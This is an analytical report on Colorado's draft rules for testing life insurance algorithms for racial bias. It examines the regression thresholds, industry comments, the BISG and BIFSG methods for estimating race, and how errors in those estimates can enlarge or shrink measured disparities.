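Here A is the chance of approval. All three racial terms are 0 for white applicants, so each coefficient b compares one group with white applicants. Coefficients in log odds are hard to interpret, so the draft has insurers convert them to marginal effects, which are differences in percentage points.

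A hypothetical insurer approves 90 percent of white applicants and 84 percent of Black applicants. Without the controls, the coefficient on Black is about −0.54 and the marginal effect is −6 percentage points, which is over the limit. Whether testing continues then depends on the number of applicants. With 200 white and 50 Black applicants, the p-value is about 0.23 and testing stops. With 4,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, the p-value is practically zero and the insurer must go on to test its variables. At this ratio of white to Black applicants, this gap becomes significant at just under 700 applicants in total.

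The American Academy of Actuaries noted in its letter that smaller companies might not have enough applicants of each race for a reliable result. The 5-point limit deals with the opposite problem, where a tiny gap is statistically significant only because the sample is very large. The Division's slides left out the limit and described a statistically significant difference as enough to require the variable test, which would be a much stricter rule for a big insurer.

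The limit on approvals is also odd because, read literally, it applies in both directions. The draft refers to a "difference" of five points or more, so an insurer that approved a group five points *more* often than white applicants would also have to take the next step. This looks like loose drafting, since that step is meant to find the causes of a "disproportionate negative outcome".

### Five optional controls

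Under the draft, the regressions "may" control for policy type, face amount (the sum the policy pays on death), age, gender and tobacco use, so insurers can choose which of these factors to include. Five optional factors allow 32 combinations, and the draft doesn't stop a company from trying them all and submitting the one with the smallest disparity. The company must tell the Division which factors it used.

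Health history is not on the list of controls. For the insurer in the earlier example, which approved 88 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B, the Division would see the full 13-point gap rather than the 6 points that remain between people with the same medical history. The American Academy of Actuaries asked how the Division had selected the controls and said that health history seemed to belong among them.

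The Division may have left medical history out of the first regression because the variable test includes it later. The first regression would then be a rough screen, and the variable test should clear an insurer whose disparity comes entirely from medical history. That arrangement would be sensible, but the variable test cannot clear any insurer.

### Comparing premiums

The premium test uses linear regression, with the premium per $1,000 of face amount as the outcome. For a customer who pays $500 a year for a $250,000 policy, that figure is $2.00. The controls and racial categories are the same as for approvals.

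Suppose 80 percent of policyholders are white and pay $2.00 on average, 20 percent are Black and pay $2.11 on average, and the difference in average payment is statistically significant. The average for all policyholders is then 0.8 × $2.00 + 0.2 × $2.11 = $2.022.

| Black policyholders' rate compared with | Calculation | Gap | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| White policyholders' average | $2.11 ÷ $2.00 | 5.5% | Test each variable |
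| Average for all policies | $2.11 ÷ $2.022 | 4.4% | Stop |

The draft's wording supports the second calculation, because it requires the insurer to determine whether the rate is at least 5 percent more than "the average premium rate per $1,000 for all policies". But the regression in the preceding step compares each group with white policyholders, and the sentences that follow refer only to "the difference in premium rate", as though the two comparisons were the same. An insurer and an examiner could both follow the text in good faith and disagree about whether this company had to do anything more.

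If the all-policy average is the right benchmark, the test becomes more lenient as the disadvantaged group grows, because its members' own premiums raise the average. It is hard to see why anyone would want this. With the 80/20 mix, Black policyholders would have to pay about 6.3 percent more than white ones to trigger the next step. With equal numbers of each, they could pay 10 percent more and the insurer would still pass.

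The draft also doesn't specify whether this calculation uses the groups' raw average premiums or averages adjusted for age and the other controls. The two could differ substantially if, for example, one group's policyholders are younger.

The American Academy of Actuaries objected that the draft defines policy type too broadly. It separates term policies by length but groups all permanent policies together, although some guarantee their terms and others do not, and some require a full medical assessment while others ask only a few questions. Suppose two permanent products cost everyone $10 and $20 per $1,000 of cover. If 20 percent of white customers and 40 percent of Black customers buy the more expensive one, white customers pay $12 on average and Black customers pay $14, a gap of nearly 17 percent, even though each product has one price for all. Face amount might account for some of the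 gap, since policies meant to pay for a funeral tend to be small. The actuaries suggested comparing people within the type of policy they had applied for. This would prevent the false alarm, but it would also hide any disparity that arose because agents steered Black customers towards the more expensive product.

### Finding the variable responsible

An insurer that exceeds either limit moves on to what the draft calls variable testing, which this report calls a coefficient-shift test. The insurer fits two regressions to the same outcome. The first includes every external variable and every traditional underwriting factor, so it now accounts for medical history. The second adds estimated race. The insurer then compares each external variable's coefficient in the two regressions.

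Under the draft, if the coefficient on an external variable "exhibits a difference", that variable is unfairly discriminatory, and so is any model that uses it. The draft sets no tolerance at this stage, so if the coefficient on a credit score were 0.412 without race and 0.409 with it, the insurer would have to fix the model. The American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that adding a variable to a regression often changes the coefficients already there, because they are all estimated together. In real data, the two coefficients will almost never match to the last decimal place. Read literally, the draft would make practically every external variable that reached this stage unfairly discriminatory. The Academy had no tolerance to propose, but offered to help the Division establish one.

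This makes the omission of health history more serious. A company whose approval gap comes entirely from medical differences would exceed the first limit, and even a trivial shift would then make its external data fail the second test. Traditional factors can't fail this way because the draft attaches no consequence to a change in their coefficients, even though they are in both regressions.

The draft also doesn't let an insurer justify a variable that fails. SB 21-169 defines unfair discrimination partly by whether an outcome goes beyond what the underlying insurance practice warrants, which seems to call for some comparison with expected losses, but the variable test doesn't include one. New York's guidance gives no numbers, but it does let an insurer defend a variable by showing that it has a legitimate purpose.

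An insurer that fails the test must "immediately take reasonable steps" to remedy the outcome, then test again to show that the remedy worked. The draft lets the insurer choose the remedy under its own risk management framework. The obvious remedy is to drop the variable.

### What the Division would receive

Insurers would have filed their first reports on 1 April 2024. For each model, a report would give:

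- the number of applications and policies in the tests, the totals overall, and the reasons for leaving any out
- the percentage of people in each estimated racial group
- the controls used, and the name and version of the model
- any difference in approval rates, and average premium rates for Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander policyholders
- if the insurer had to test its variables, a list of all of them, the coefficients on the external ones, and the details and timing of any remedy

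The list does not include the average premium for white policyholders or for all policies. Without at least one of these, the Division could not calculate the premium gap under either reading of the rule. It could request the figures, but a report meant to show compliance should contain them.

### The life insurers' alternative

ACLI, the life insurers' trade body, criticized Colorado's approach before the testing draft existed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* quotes ACLI's senior actuary, Brian Bayerle, calling an earlier draft rule on governance "extremely prescriptive". In June 2024, ACLI presented its own version of the testing regulation.

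According to Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, ACLI would let insurers estimate race with BIFSG, BISG or another approved method, and would give them more freedom to choose the control variables and the outcomes to test. The Division's draft tests for racial disparities in what happens to applicants. ACLI would also have the regression account for the model's own output, so its version would test for disparities beyond those already in that output.

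This last change could make the test largely uninformative. Suppose the insurer with the 13-point gap uses a model that turns medical history and an outside score into a chance of approval, and always follows the model. If the analyst adds the model's output as a control, the gap disappears, because applicants with the same output get the same treatment whatever their race. If underwriters sometimes overrode the model, the test might still detect that they did so more often for one group. But it could not detect disparities produced by the model, which are the main concern of SB 21-169.

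The proposal looks better if the outcome is actual deaths. A regression of deaths on race and the model's output would show whether members of one group live longer than the model predicts, in which case the insurer has been overstating their risk. Many actuaries would consider this a fair test, but it would take a long time because most people who buy life insurance this year will live for decades. The proposal's value therefore depends largely on which outcomes insurers could choose.

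The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) asked in a letter of 12 July 2024 whether "model outcome" in the formula meant the algorithm's result. It noted that this result might already reflect the control variables, in which case the regression would include them twice. The Academy welcomed the choice of methods for estimating race and suggested running several to get a range of results. In 2023, it complained that BIFSG could give different answers depending on the Census data and on whether the insurer used probabilities or a single category for each person. The Division's draft does not specify whether to use probabilities or single categories, as Milliman also noted.

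The July letter also contains a possible fix for the variable test. ACLI's draft, like the Division's, has a step for identifying the variables that contribute to a disparity, and the actuaries wanted that step to cover only variables that contribute "materially." This would exclude the credit score whose coefficient moved from 0.412 to 0.409, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as material. The actuaries also asked how insurers could remedy a problem other than by removing variables.

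More fundamentally, the actuaries questioned whether to begin with a regression at all. People buy life insurance voluntarily, and a company might receive too few applications in Colorado to produce a statistically significant result after dividing them by product and underwriting method. The actuaries proposed examining the data for problems before building a model. That could catch some errors early, but it would be a poor replacement for testing outcomes, which can be unequal even when the data are clean.

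After a meeting on 3 September, the American Academy of Actuaries wrote again, agreeing with participants that premiums are generally not a good outcome to test because they depend on many factors outside the models. This is a fair point about noise in the data, but a model can also disadvantage people by placing them in a more expensive risk class. If an insurer approved everyone but charged one group more, a test of approvals alone would miss the difference. The Academy also asked ACLI to update its proposal to reflect the comments, and again pressed for rules on small samples.

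### Consumer groups and an audit company

Most of the recorded objections to the Division's draft came from people who found it too rigid. The Consumer Federation of America, ACLI and the Academy had all presented at the Division's earlier meetings on life insurance. But Milliman's March 2024 account of the comments mentions consumer groups only in its discussion of car insurance. The Federation and the Center for Economic Justice wanted the Division to apply its life insurance governance rules to car insurers with virtually no changes. This shows that they supported the governance rules, but not what they thought of BIFSG, the five controls or the 5 percent limits.

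Holistic AI, a company that sells AI audits, argued that the test should be tougher. It objected that the test estimates race instead of using self-reported data and leaves out the other traits the statute protects. It also called for independent testing. The company has a commercial interest in that, but the concern is reasonable when insurers choose their own controls and calculate their own results.

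Its most specific criticism was that the draft compares every group with white applicants rather than with the group that does best. Suppose an insurer approves 94 percent of Asian applicants, 90 percent of white applicants and 86 percent of Black applicants. Both minority groups are within 5 points of the white rate, so testing stops, even though the Asian and Black rates differ by 8 points.

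## How is race estimated when insurers do not record it?

Life insurers generally don't know their applicants' race, so Colorado's draft would have them estimate it from names and addresses. US lending regulators estimated race the same way in the 2010s, in a case that led to a record settlement and a long fight in Congress.

### Why insurers lack the data

Insurers do not record race partly for legal reasons. New York, for example, restricts questions about race on insurance forms. The ban is clearer for lenders. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, creditors generally may not ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Xin and colleagues note that home mortgages are the main exception, because federal law requires mortgage lenders to collect and report race.

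Custom probably matters too. After the lawsuits over race-based burial policies, a life insurer could easily show that it no longer priced by race by leaving the question off its application. Customers may also be reluctant to answer, since they could reasonably suspect that a question about race on an insurance form affects the price. Even LinkedIn, which does not set premiums, has this information for only about 6 percent of its US members. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) add in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* that those who answer are not a random sample.

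Finally, race data can create legal risk. A company that has the data can calculate its own disparities, and a court or regulator may later ask why it did nothing to address them. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) describes individual race data as sometimes "legally precarious" to obtain. An insurer without such data avoids that risk but can't show that it treats racial groups alike.

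### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, published it in 2009 to study disparities in health care. It starts with the Census Bureau's list of all surnames held by at least 100 people, which gives the percentage of holders in each racial group. These percentages provide P(r | s), the probability that someone with surname *s* belongs to group *r*.

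The address *g* is new evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the way to update a probability on new evidence. Multiply each group's probability by the chance of seeing that evidence if the person belongs to the group, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r, s) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′, s)

The sum runs over all groups r′. The difficulty is P(g | r, s), the share of, say, Black people named Smith who live in a particular area, because the Census Bureau does not publish it. It does publish enough to calculate P(g | r), the share of all Black people who live there. BISG substitutes one for the other:

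P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

This is valid if surname and address are independent given race, meaning that among people of the same race, surname does not help predict address.

Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain surname are white, 35 percent are Black, 3 percent are Hispanic and 2 percent are Asian. An applicant has this surname, and Black people nationwide are four times as likely to live in the applicant's area as people in each of the other three groups.

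| Group | Share of people with the surname | Relative share of the group living in the area | Product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 | 60 | 29% |
| Black | 35% | 4 | 140 | 68% |
| Hispanic | 3% | 1 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Asian | 2% | 1 | 2 | 1% |

The products add up to 205, so the applicant's probability of being Black is 140 ÷ 205, or about 68 percent. The area need not be mostly Black for the probability to be this high. Based on national figures for the adult population, it would be about half white and 35 percent Black. Multiplying the surname percentages by those local percentages would put the probability at only 29 percent, which is too low. The surname figures already reflect that the country has far more white people than Black people, and multiplying by the local mix would count this twice.

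BIFSG adds the first name, *f*, as a third piece of evidence:

P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) · P(f | r) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(f | r′) · P(g | r′)

If the applicant's first name is half as common among Black people as in each other group, the estimated probability that the applicant is Black falls from 68 to 52 percent, and the probability that the applicant is white rises from 29 to 44 percent. LinkedIn's researchers used only BISG because the first-name figures come from a separate dataset that the Census Bureau did not produce.

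Ioan Voicu added first names to BISG in 2018, producing BIFSG. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* wrongly defines BIFSG as a method "developed by the RAND corporation". The error matters more because the draft doesn't give the formula or name the tables to use.

### Where the assumption fails

Relatives often live near each other, and so do people whose families came from the same country. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2024) gives the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common. Across the river in Manhattan, an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. BISG counts both groups as Asian, so it treats someone named Kim as no more likely to live in Fort Lee than any other Asian American. BIFSG also assumes that first names are independent of surnames and addresses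 given race, which is doubtful for the same reason.

To see how much this matters, Greengard and Gelman built a version of BISG from the exact name, address and race figures for Florida's registered voters, leaving the independence assumption as the source of error. It underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88 percent of counties, and in nearly half the counties it was off by at least a quarter. The results for Asian and Pacific Islander voters were similar. A tiny rural county counts the same as Miami-Dade in these figures, so they don't mean that BISG missed a quarter of Florida's Hispanic voters.

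The two statisticians also propose a correction. They adjust the BISG estimates until the totals match a survey of the state's racial make-up and the number of people with each surname in each place, which they take from state voter files. In their main comparison for Florida in 2020, this cut the average error from 10 percent to 4 percent. Insurers could use the same method, but people who apply for life insurance may differ from registered voters.

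Some people also fall outside the method altogether. The Census list covers about 90 percent of the population. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, tried BISG on 216,798 mortgage applications, it had to drop about 12 percent, nearly all because the surname was not on the list. Colorado's draft tells insurers to estimate race for *all* applicants without explaining what to do about these names. (RAND's researchers kept such people in and gave them the average racial mix for unlisted names.)

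The draft also has only four racial categories, while the Census tables have six. It omits American Indian or Alaska Native and multiracial, and BISG can barely identify people in either group. In the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), the correlation between estimated and reported race was 0.70 for Black applicants but only 0.06 for American Indian applicants. Omitting these groups is defensible, but a Native American applicant would presumably be assigned to one of the four remaining categories.

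For the larger groups, BISG is clearly better than address or surname alone. For Black applicants, the correlation is 0.70 using BISG, 0.58 using only address and 0.40 using only surname. Zhang, an economist at the national bank regulator, also found in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (2018) that BISG predicted reported race best.

### Labels or probabilities

BISG and BIFSG produce probabilities, but the regressions in Colorado's draft use "dummy variables" for race. A dummy variable is normally 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, which implies that the insurer must give each applicant a single label. The applicant in the example would be labeled Black and get the same value as someone with a 99 percent estimated probability of being Black.

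If the estimates are right, about 68 of every 100 applicants with that surname in that area are Black and 29 are white. Labelling everyone by their most likely group counts all 100 as Black, so the white applicants' approvals and premiums are included in the averages for Black applicants.

Some analysts assign a label only when the probability reaches a threshold such as 80 percent. None of the 100 applicants would then be labeled Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the draft's regression treats an applicant with a zero for all three groups as white. Unless the insurer removed these people, the white comparison group would include 68 Black applicants.

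The alternative is to use the probabilities directly. The applicant's value for Black would be 0.68 instead of 1, with 0.015 for Hispanic and 0.01 for Asian. To calculate a group's approval rate this way, add up the group's probabilities for everyone the insurer approved and divide by the sum for all applicants. Here are four invented applicants, with only two groups for simplicity:

| Applicant | Probability Black | Probability white | Decision |
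|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Refused |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Approved |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Refused |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Approved |

If the analyst assigns each applicant their most likely race, applicants 1 and 2 are Black, 3 and 4 are white, and both groups have an approval rate of 50 percent. If the analyst weights applicants by their probabilities instead, the Black rate is 0.75 ÷ 2.10, or 36 percent, and the white rate is 1.25 ÷ 1.90, or 66 percent. If the analyst drops everyone whose most likely race has a probability below 80 percent, only applicants 1 and 4 remain, and the rates are 0 percent for Black applicants and 100 percent for white applicants. An example with four people is extreme, but the rule for handling uncertain applicants can clearly change the result.

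After the exclusions, the CFPB's mortgage data covered 190,435 real applicants, whose race was known because mortgage lenders must record it.

| Way of counting | Hispanic applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by lenders | 11,073 | 11,871 |
| Sum of probabilities | 11,516 | 14,262 |
| Label at 50% or more | 10,848 | 9,714 |
| Label at 80% or more | 8,314 | 5,210 |

The 80 percent threshold missed a quarter of the Hispanic total and more than half of the Black total. A 50 percent threshold came much closer, but partly because its errors cancelled out. Of the 9,714 people it labelled Black, 2,620 were not, and it missed 4,777 Black people.

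Adding up probabilities also produced errors, overstating the number of Black applicants by 20 percent. The CFPB suggested that this might be because mortgage applicants are more likely to be white than the population in the Census tables. Only 54 percent of applicants with an estimated 60 to 70 percent probability of being Black, like the one in the example, were Black. Life insurance applicants may also differ from their neighbours, so insurers should not assume that 68 percent of the applicants given a 68 percent probability of being Black are Black.

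Probabilities still seem the better choice, because they keep information that is lost with labels. But Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite a proof that weighting by probability can give a biased estimate of the disparity even with unlimited data.

### The Ally Bank case

The CFPB used BISG to enforce the law before publishing its assessment of the method. In December 2013, the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty. The CFPB called this the federal government's largest settlement over discrimination in car loans.

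Ally didn't usually deal with car buyers directly. It quoted a dealer an interest rate based on the buyer's risk, let the dealer charge more, and shared the extra revenue with the dealer. The agencies concluded that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers paid higher markups than similar white borrowers between April 2011 and December 2013. The Department of Justice put the average cost at $200 to $300 over the life of a loan. Ally settled but, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom, said it did not believe there was measurable discrimination by dealers.

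Because nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, the CFPB estimated how many belonged to minorities by adding up their BISG probabilities. Edgeworth Economics' *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016) gives the example of a Ms Smith in Washington, D.C., who had a 74.7 percent probability of being white and a 20.4 percent probability of being Black. Her loan would have added about 0.2 to the estimated number of Black borrowers.

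That works for estimating a total, but the settlement also required sending cheques to individuals, so each borrower had to be either included or excluded. F&I and Showroom reported that the Justice Department first proposed a cautious method that would have paid only 36,000 to 143,000 people. The algorithm could not confidently classify nearly 200,000 borrowers, according to *White borrowers get refunds in discrimination settlement*, and the final process relied partly on asking non-minorities to opt out. According to the CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*, the settlement administrator identified about 301,000 borrowers and co-borrowers on roughly 235,000 loans. Republican staff in Congress argued that the CFPB had designed the process to match the number it had already announced.

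Colorado's draft would largely avoid this problem because its remedy is to fix the model, which doesn't require an insurer to decide which applicants to compensate.

### The criticism in Congress

Members of both parties had been asking since 2013 how the CFPB measured discrimination, but it did not publish its method until September 2014, nine months after the settlement. The sharpest attack came in *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee that the committee never officially adopted. The staff had obtained internal memos in which CFPB officials acknowledged that some commercial methods were probably better at identifying individuals. The officials preferred public data because lenders could then use the same method to check themselves.

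BISG did worst in one lender's test on its own mortgage applicants, where it identified only about 19 of every 100 Black applicants, and only 54 percent of those it identified as Black were Black. This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whom to pay. It is a weaker objection to the CFPB's estimate of how many minority borrowers there were, because the agency added up probabilities instead of labeling each borrower. The result also depends heavily on the customers and on the probability threshold for labeling someone. In the CFPB's own sample, BISG identified 39 of every 100 Black applicants at a threshold of 80 percent and 60 at a threshold of 50 percent.

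The critics had a stronger case about the agency's use of mortgage data. The agency used those data to show that BISG worked, then attributed the overcount of minorities to mortgage applicants being unrepresentative. One of its officials had pointed out in a draft that the two arguments might seem contradictory.

Another objection would apply even if the CFPB had known every borrower's race. Suppose one dealer sells cars cheaply but adds 2.5 percentage points to the interest rate on every loan, while another charges more for the car and adds nothing. If 80 percent of the first dealer's customers are Hispanic and 80 percent of the second's are white, Hispanic borrowers pay an average markup of 2 points and white borrowers 0.5, even though each dealer treats all its customers alike. In three later cases, CFPB staff found that controlling for credit tier, loan length and whether the car was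 new or used cut the markup gaps for Black and Hispanic borrowers by about half. The political fight tended to merge the question of whether those controls were fair with the separate question of whether the agency had guessed race correctly.

In May 2018, Congress and President Trump cancelled the CFPB's guidance on car lending. They left the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B unchanged, so lenders still could not discriminate and generally could not ask about race.

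### Other ways to get the data

The simplest alternative is to ask people their race. Mortgage lending shows that asking can work on a large scale when the law requires it, although some applicants don't answer. Some health plans have self-reported race data from their members, and RAND's researchers used such data to check BISG. A voluntary question is less promising. LinkedIn considered statistically adjusting its survey results to account for who chose to answer, but its researchers did not think the results would be reliable enough to base decisions on.

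A trusted third party could hold the data, so the insurer never sees an individual's race. The Federal Trade Commission did something similar for its 2007 study of credit-based scores, using Social Security records. A state regulator could do the same, but it would need access to a suitable source of race data, and customers would need to trust that insurers would not get the results.

Airbnb uses an outside partner for its Project Lighthouse, which measures whether hosts accept guests of different perceived races at different rates. Airbnb encrypts the data it exchanges with the partner and makes each record look the same as several others, so that individuals are hard to pick out. The partner still estimates race, however. Perceived race may be the right measure when a host decides whether to accept a guest, but it is less obviously right for an insurance algorithm that never sees the applicant.

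LinkedIn tests its AI systems without an outside partner. One part of the company holds the information for estimating race, and another holds the results of the AI system being tested. For each test, they exchange encrypted data to calculate group results without either side learning an individual member's race and outcome. LinkedIn keeps only the group totals. It also adds random noise to the survey answers, a technique called differential privacy, to make it hard to work out what any one member said. Members can opt out.

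An insurer and a regulator could divide the work in a similar way, though Colorado's regressions would be harder to run on encrypted data than simple group averages would be to calculate. But encryption protects race estimates without making them more accurate, and LinkedIn's system still gets most of its race information from BISG, as does a system that Meta uses to measure fairness in advertising.

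A cheaper compromise would be to ask a sample of customers for their race and use their answers to improve the estimates for everyone else. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues developed two methods for doing this. One starts with Census figures for an area and updates them using data on people there whose race and outcome, such as getting a loan, are both known. In tests on home loan and voter data, both methods gave better estimates of disparities. A life insurer would need self-reported race for some of its own applicants, and ideally someone else would hold that data. Colorado's draft does not require insurers to collect such a sample, even to check whether BIFSG works on their own applicants.

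## How far can errors in estimated race distort a test?

An insurer that never checks its race estimates could report a disparity much larger or smaller than the true one. Researchers have found errors in both directions, even among voters in a single state. The direction of the error depends largely on whether the outcome varies with people's race or with their address.

### Each estimated group is a mixture

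The simplest version of the test is a linear regression of premiums on race, with no controls. The coefficient for Black customers is their average premium minus the white average. If the insurer has put some people in the wrong group, the regression averages whoever is there. Xin and colleagues express this as a formula:

estimated average for group *j* = Σ n(k→j) · β(k) / N(j)

Here N(j) is the number of people labelled *j*, n(k→j) is how many of them really belong to group *k*, and β(k) is the true average for group *k*. The estimate for label *j* is an average of the true group averages, weighted by each group's true share of the people labelled *j*. This assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their true group, an assumption that matters a great deal.

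With only two groups, A and B, the formula reduces to

estimated gap = true gap × (share of B among people labelled B − share of B among people labelled A)

The term in brackets is 1 if every label is right and smaller otherwise, so wrong labels shrink the gap. With more than two groups, wrong labels can also widen a gap, because the label for the group with the higher average can pick up people from a third group whose average is higher still. Xin and colleagues prove that the overall spread between groups can't grow if the errors cancel out between each pair of groups, for example if as many white people are labeled Black as Black people are labeled white.

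They tried this on North Carolina's voter file, which records self-reported race. They took 1,851,858 voters with driving licences and labelled each with the most likely race according to BIFSG.

| Reported race | Labelled Black | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 280,480 | 140,072 |
| White | 82,036 | 1,126,267 |
| Hispanic | 3,983 | 12,409 |
| Asian | 1,836 | 6,533 |
| Other | 11,346 | 22,671 |
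| Total | 379,681 | 1,307,952 |

About 81 percent of labels were right. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9 percent are Black, which the paper gives as its accuracy for Black voters. Of the voters who are actually Black, only 65 percent were labelled Black, and 32 percent were labelled white.

The paper describes the errors between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced. That seems generous, since 1.7 Black voters were labelled white for every white voter labelled Black. The proof about the overall spread therefore doesn't strictly apply here, but the weighted average does.

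In this study, Black voters' car insurance premiums averaged $2.655 a month more than white voters'. With the true averages for all five groups, the formula gives an average premium $2.08 above the true white average for people labelled Black and $0.37 above it for people labelled white. Mixing alone therefore reduces the gap to $1.71, or by about a third.

An error of this size could easily change the result of Colorado's draft test. If the same error rates apply between Black and white applicants, the term in brackets is about 0.66. An insurer with a true approval gap of 7 percentage points would then measure a gap of about 4.6 points. That is under the 5-point limit, so testing would stop. Including more applicants would not help, because it would reduce the standard error but not the mixing of the groups.

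### Why the measured gap grew instead

When Xin and colleagues ran the regression on the actual premiums, estimated race made the gap *larger*.

They had collected average monthly premiums from the website CarInsurance.com for the 100 North Carolina ZIP codes with the most voters. All the prices were for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord with the state's minimum liability cover. They assigned each voter the average price for their ZIP code, age group and gender. The amounts below are in dollars per month, and the paper's sample records have premiums of $30 to $36.

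| Black–white gap | Reported race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| No controls, mixing alone | – | $1.712 |
| No controls, actual premiums | $2.655 | $3.421 |
| Controls for age and gender | $2.550 | $3.263 |
| Controls for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment | $1.736 | $2.272 |

To isolate the mixing, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their reported race and then ran the regression on the labels. With actual premiums, estimated race overstated the gap by 29 percent without controls and 31 percent with all of them. The Hispanic and Asian gaps were much closer between reported and estimated race, differing by at most about 5 percent with controls.

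The gap grew because the mislabelled people were not typical of their racial groups. BIFSG relies partly on address, so the white voters it labels Black tend to live in areas with many Black residents. Premiums were generally higher in those areas, so these voters raised the average for the group labelled Black. Black voters labelled white tend to live in mostly white areas, where premiums were lower, so the average for the group labelled white stayed low.

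Xin and colleagues checked for this pattern across the 100 ZIP codes. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the statewide share, the number of people labelled Black minus the real number rose by about 22. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, but its results fit only this one.) Some link between labelling errors and premiums remained after they adjusted for each area's racial make-up, income, poverty and unemployment.

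The study's design makes this kind of error unusually likely. In the study, two people of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code always have the same premium, whatever their race, credit or driving record. The whole racial gap therefore comes from location, age and gender, and the race estimate also uses location. A real insurer's prices also vary between neighbours of the same age and gender, which would weaken the link between price and estimated race. The study shows that using estimated race can enlarge a gap, but its 30 percent figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect for a real insurer.

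### Race or address

The same method can produce estimates that are too high or too low. To see why, suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 100 loan applicants. In North, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B. In South, 30 belong to A and 70 to B. An analyst who knows only the applicants' addresses can label everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B, or can weight each person by probability, counting someone in North as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B.

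Suppose three lenders serve these applicants:

- The race-based lender approves 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B in both neighbourhoods.
- The address-based lender approves everyone in North and nobody in South.
- The mixed lender approves 80 percent of A and 60 percent of B in North, and 40 percent of A and 20 percent of B in South.

| Lender | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using probabilities |
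|---|---|---|---|
| Race-based | 40 points | 16 points | 6 points |
| Address-based | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Mixed | 36 points | 48 points | 19 points |

The address-based lender comes from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018). Its 40-point gap becomes 100 points under the estimated labels because every approved member of B is labeled A and every refused member of A is labeled B. For the race-based lender, mislabeled people are typical of their true group, so the errors distort the gap only by mixing the two groups.

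Using probabilities avoids the exaggeration but often understates the gap. Chen and colleagues show that, with plenty of data, the error in a group's approval rate is

error = − (average covariance of group membership and approval among people with the same address) / (group's share of applicants)

The covariance is zero if neighbours of different races have the same chance of approval, as they do with the address-based lender. If members of A do better than their neighbours in B, the formula lowers A's estimated rate and raises B's. This is a weakness in a discrimination test, since unequal treatment of neighbours is one of the main things the test should detect.

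Weighting by probability would be accurate for an algorithm if the race estimate used every input to the insurer's model, because people with identical inputs would get identical decisions. But a life insurer's model may use prescriptions and credit history, which the Census tables behind BIFSG don't link to race.

Chen and colleagues also tested both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records omit surnames, so the researchers estimated race from the neighbourhood alone. Labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while probabilities understated them. Raising the probability required for a label from 50 to 90 percent made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5 to 63 percent. The lower threshold did better partly because two errors happened to offset each other,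 so it might do worse on other data.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) used BISG to study party registration among a million North Carolina voters, and both approaches understated the racial gap. The actual share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher than the share of white voters. Using labels gave a gap of 32.5 points, and using probabilities gave 24.1.

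This is the opposite of the premium result, but the two are compatible. Black and white neighbours often belong to different parties, so party registration resembles the race-based lender. In the premium data, neighbours of the same age and gender always pay the same, as with the address-based lender. Life insurance probably falls in between. Medical history varies a lot between neighbours, while credit and home ownership follow neighbourhoods more closely. The direction of the error for a particular insurer would be hard to predict without knowing the race of some of its applicants.

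### When lenders know how regulators estimate race

The errors also matter when a company can adjust to them. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, studied small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace. They matched about 12,000 applicants to LinkedIn photos and used an image classifier, with human checks, to judge whether each applicant was Black. By this measure, lenders approved non-Black applicants 2.3 percentage points more often than Black ones. The gap was 1.3 points when race was estimated with BISG instead.

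The photo method also estimates race, but seems much more accurate. Among borrowers in a federal pandemic loan programme who had reported their race, its estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with being Black, compared with 0.52 for BISG.

Greenwald and colleagues model how regulation could widen the difference between the measured and real gaps. Suppose a regulator wants a lender to narrow its approval gap but can see only the BISG estimates of race. The lender can comply by approving more people whose names and addresses give them a high BISG probability of being Black, including white people in mostly Black areas. Among applicants with the same BISG probability, the gap between Black and white applicants stays the same. The measured gap therefore falls by more than the real one.

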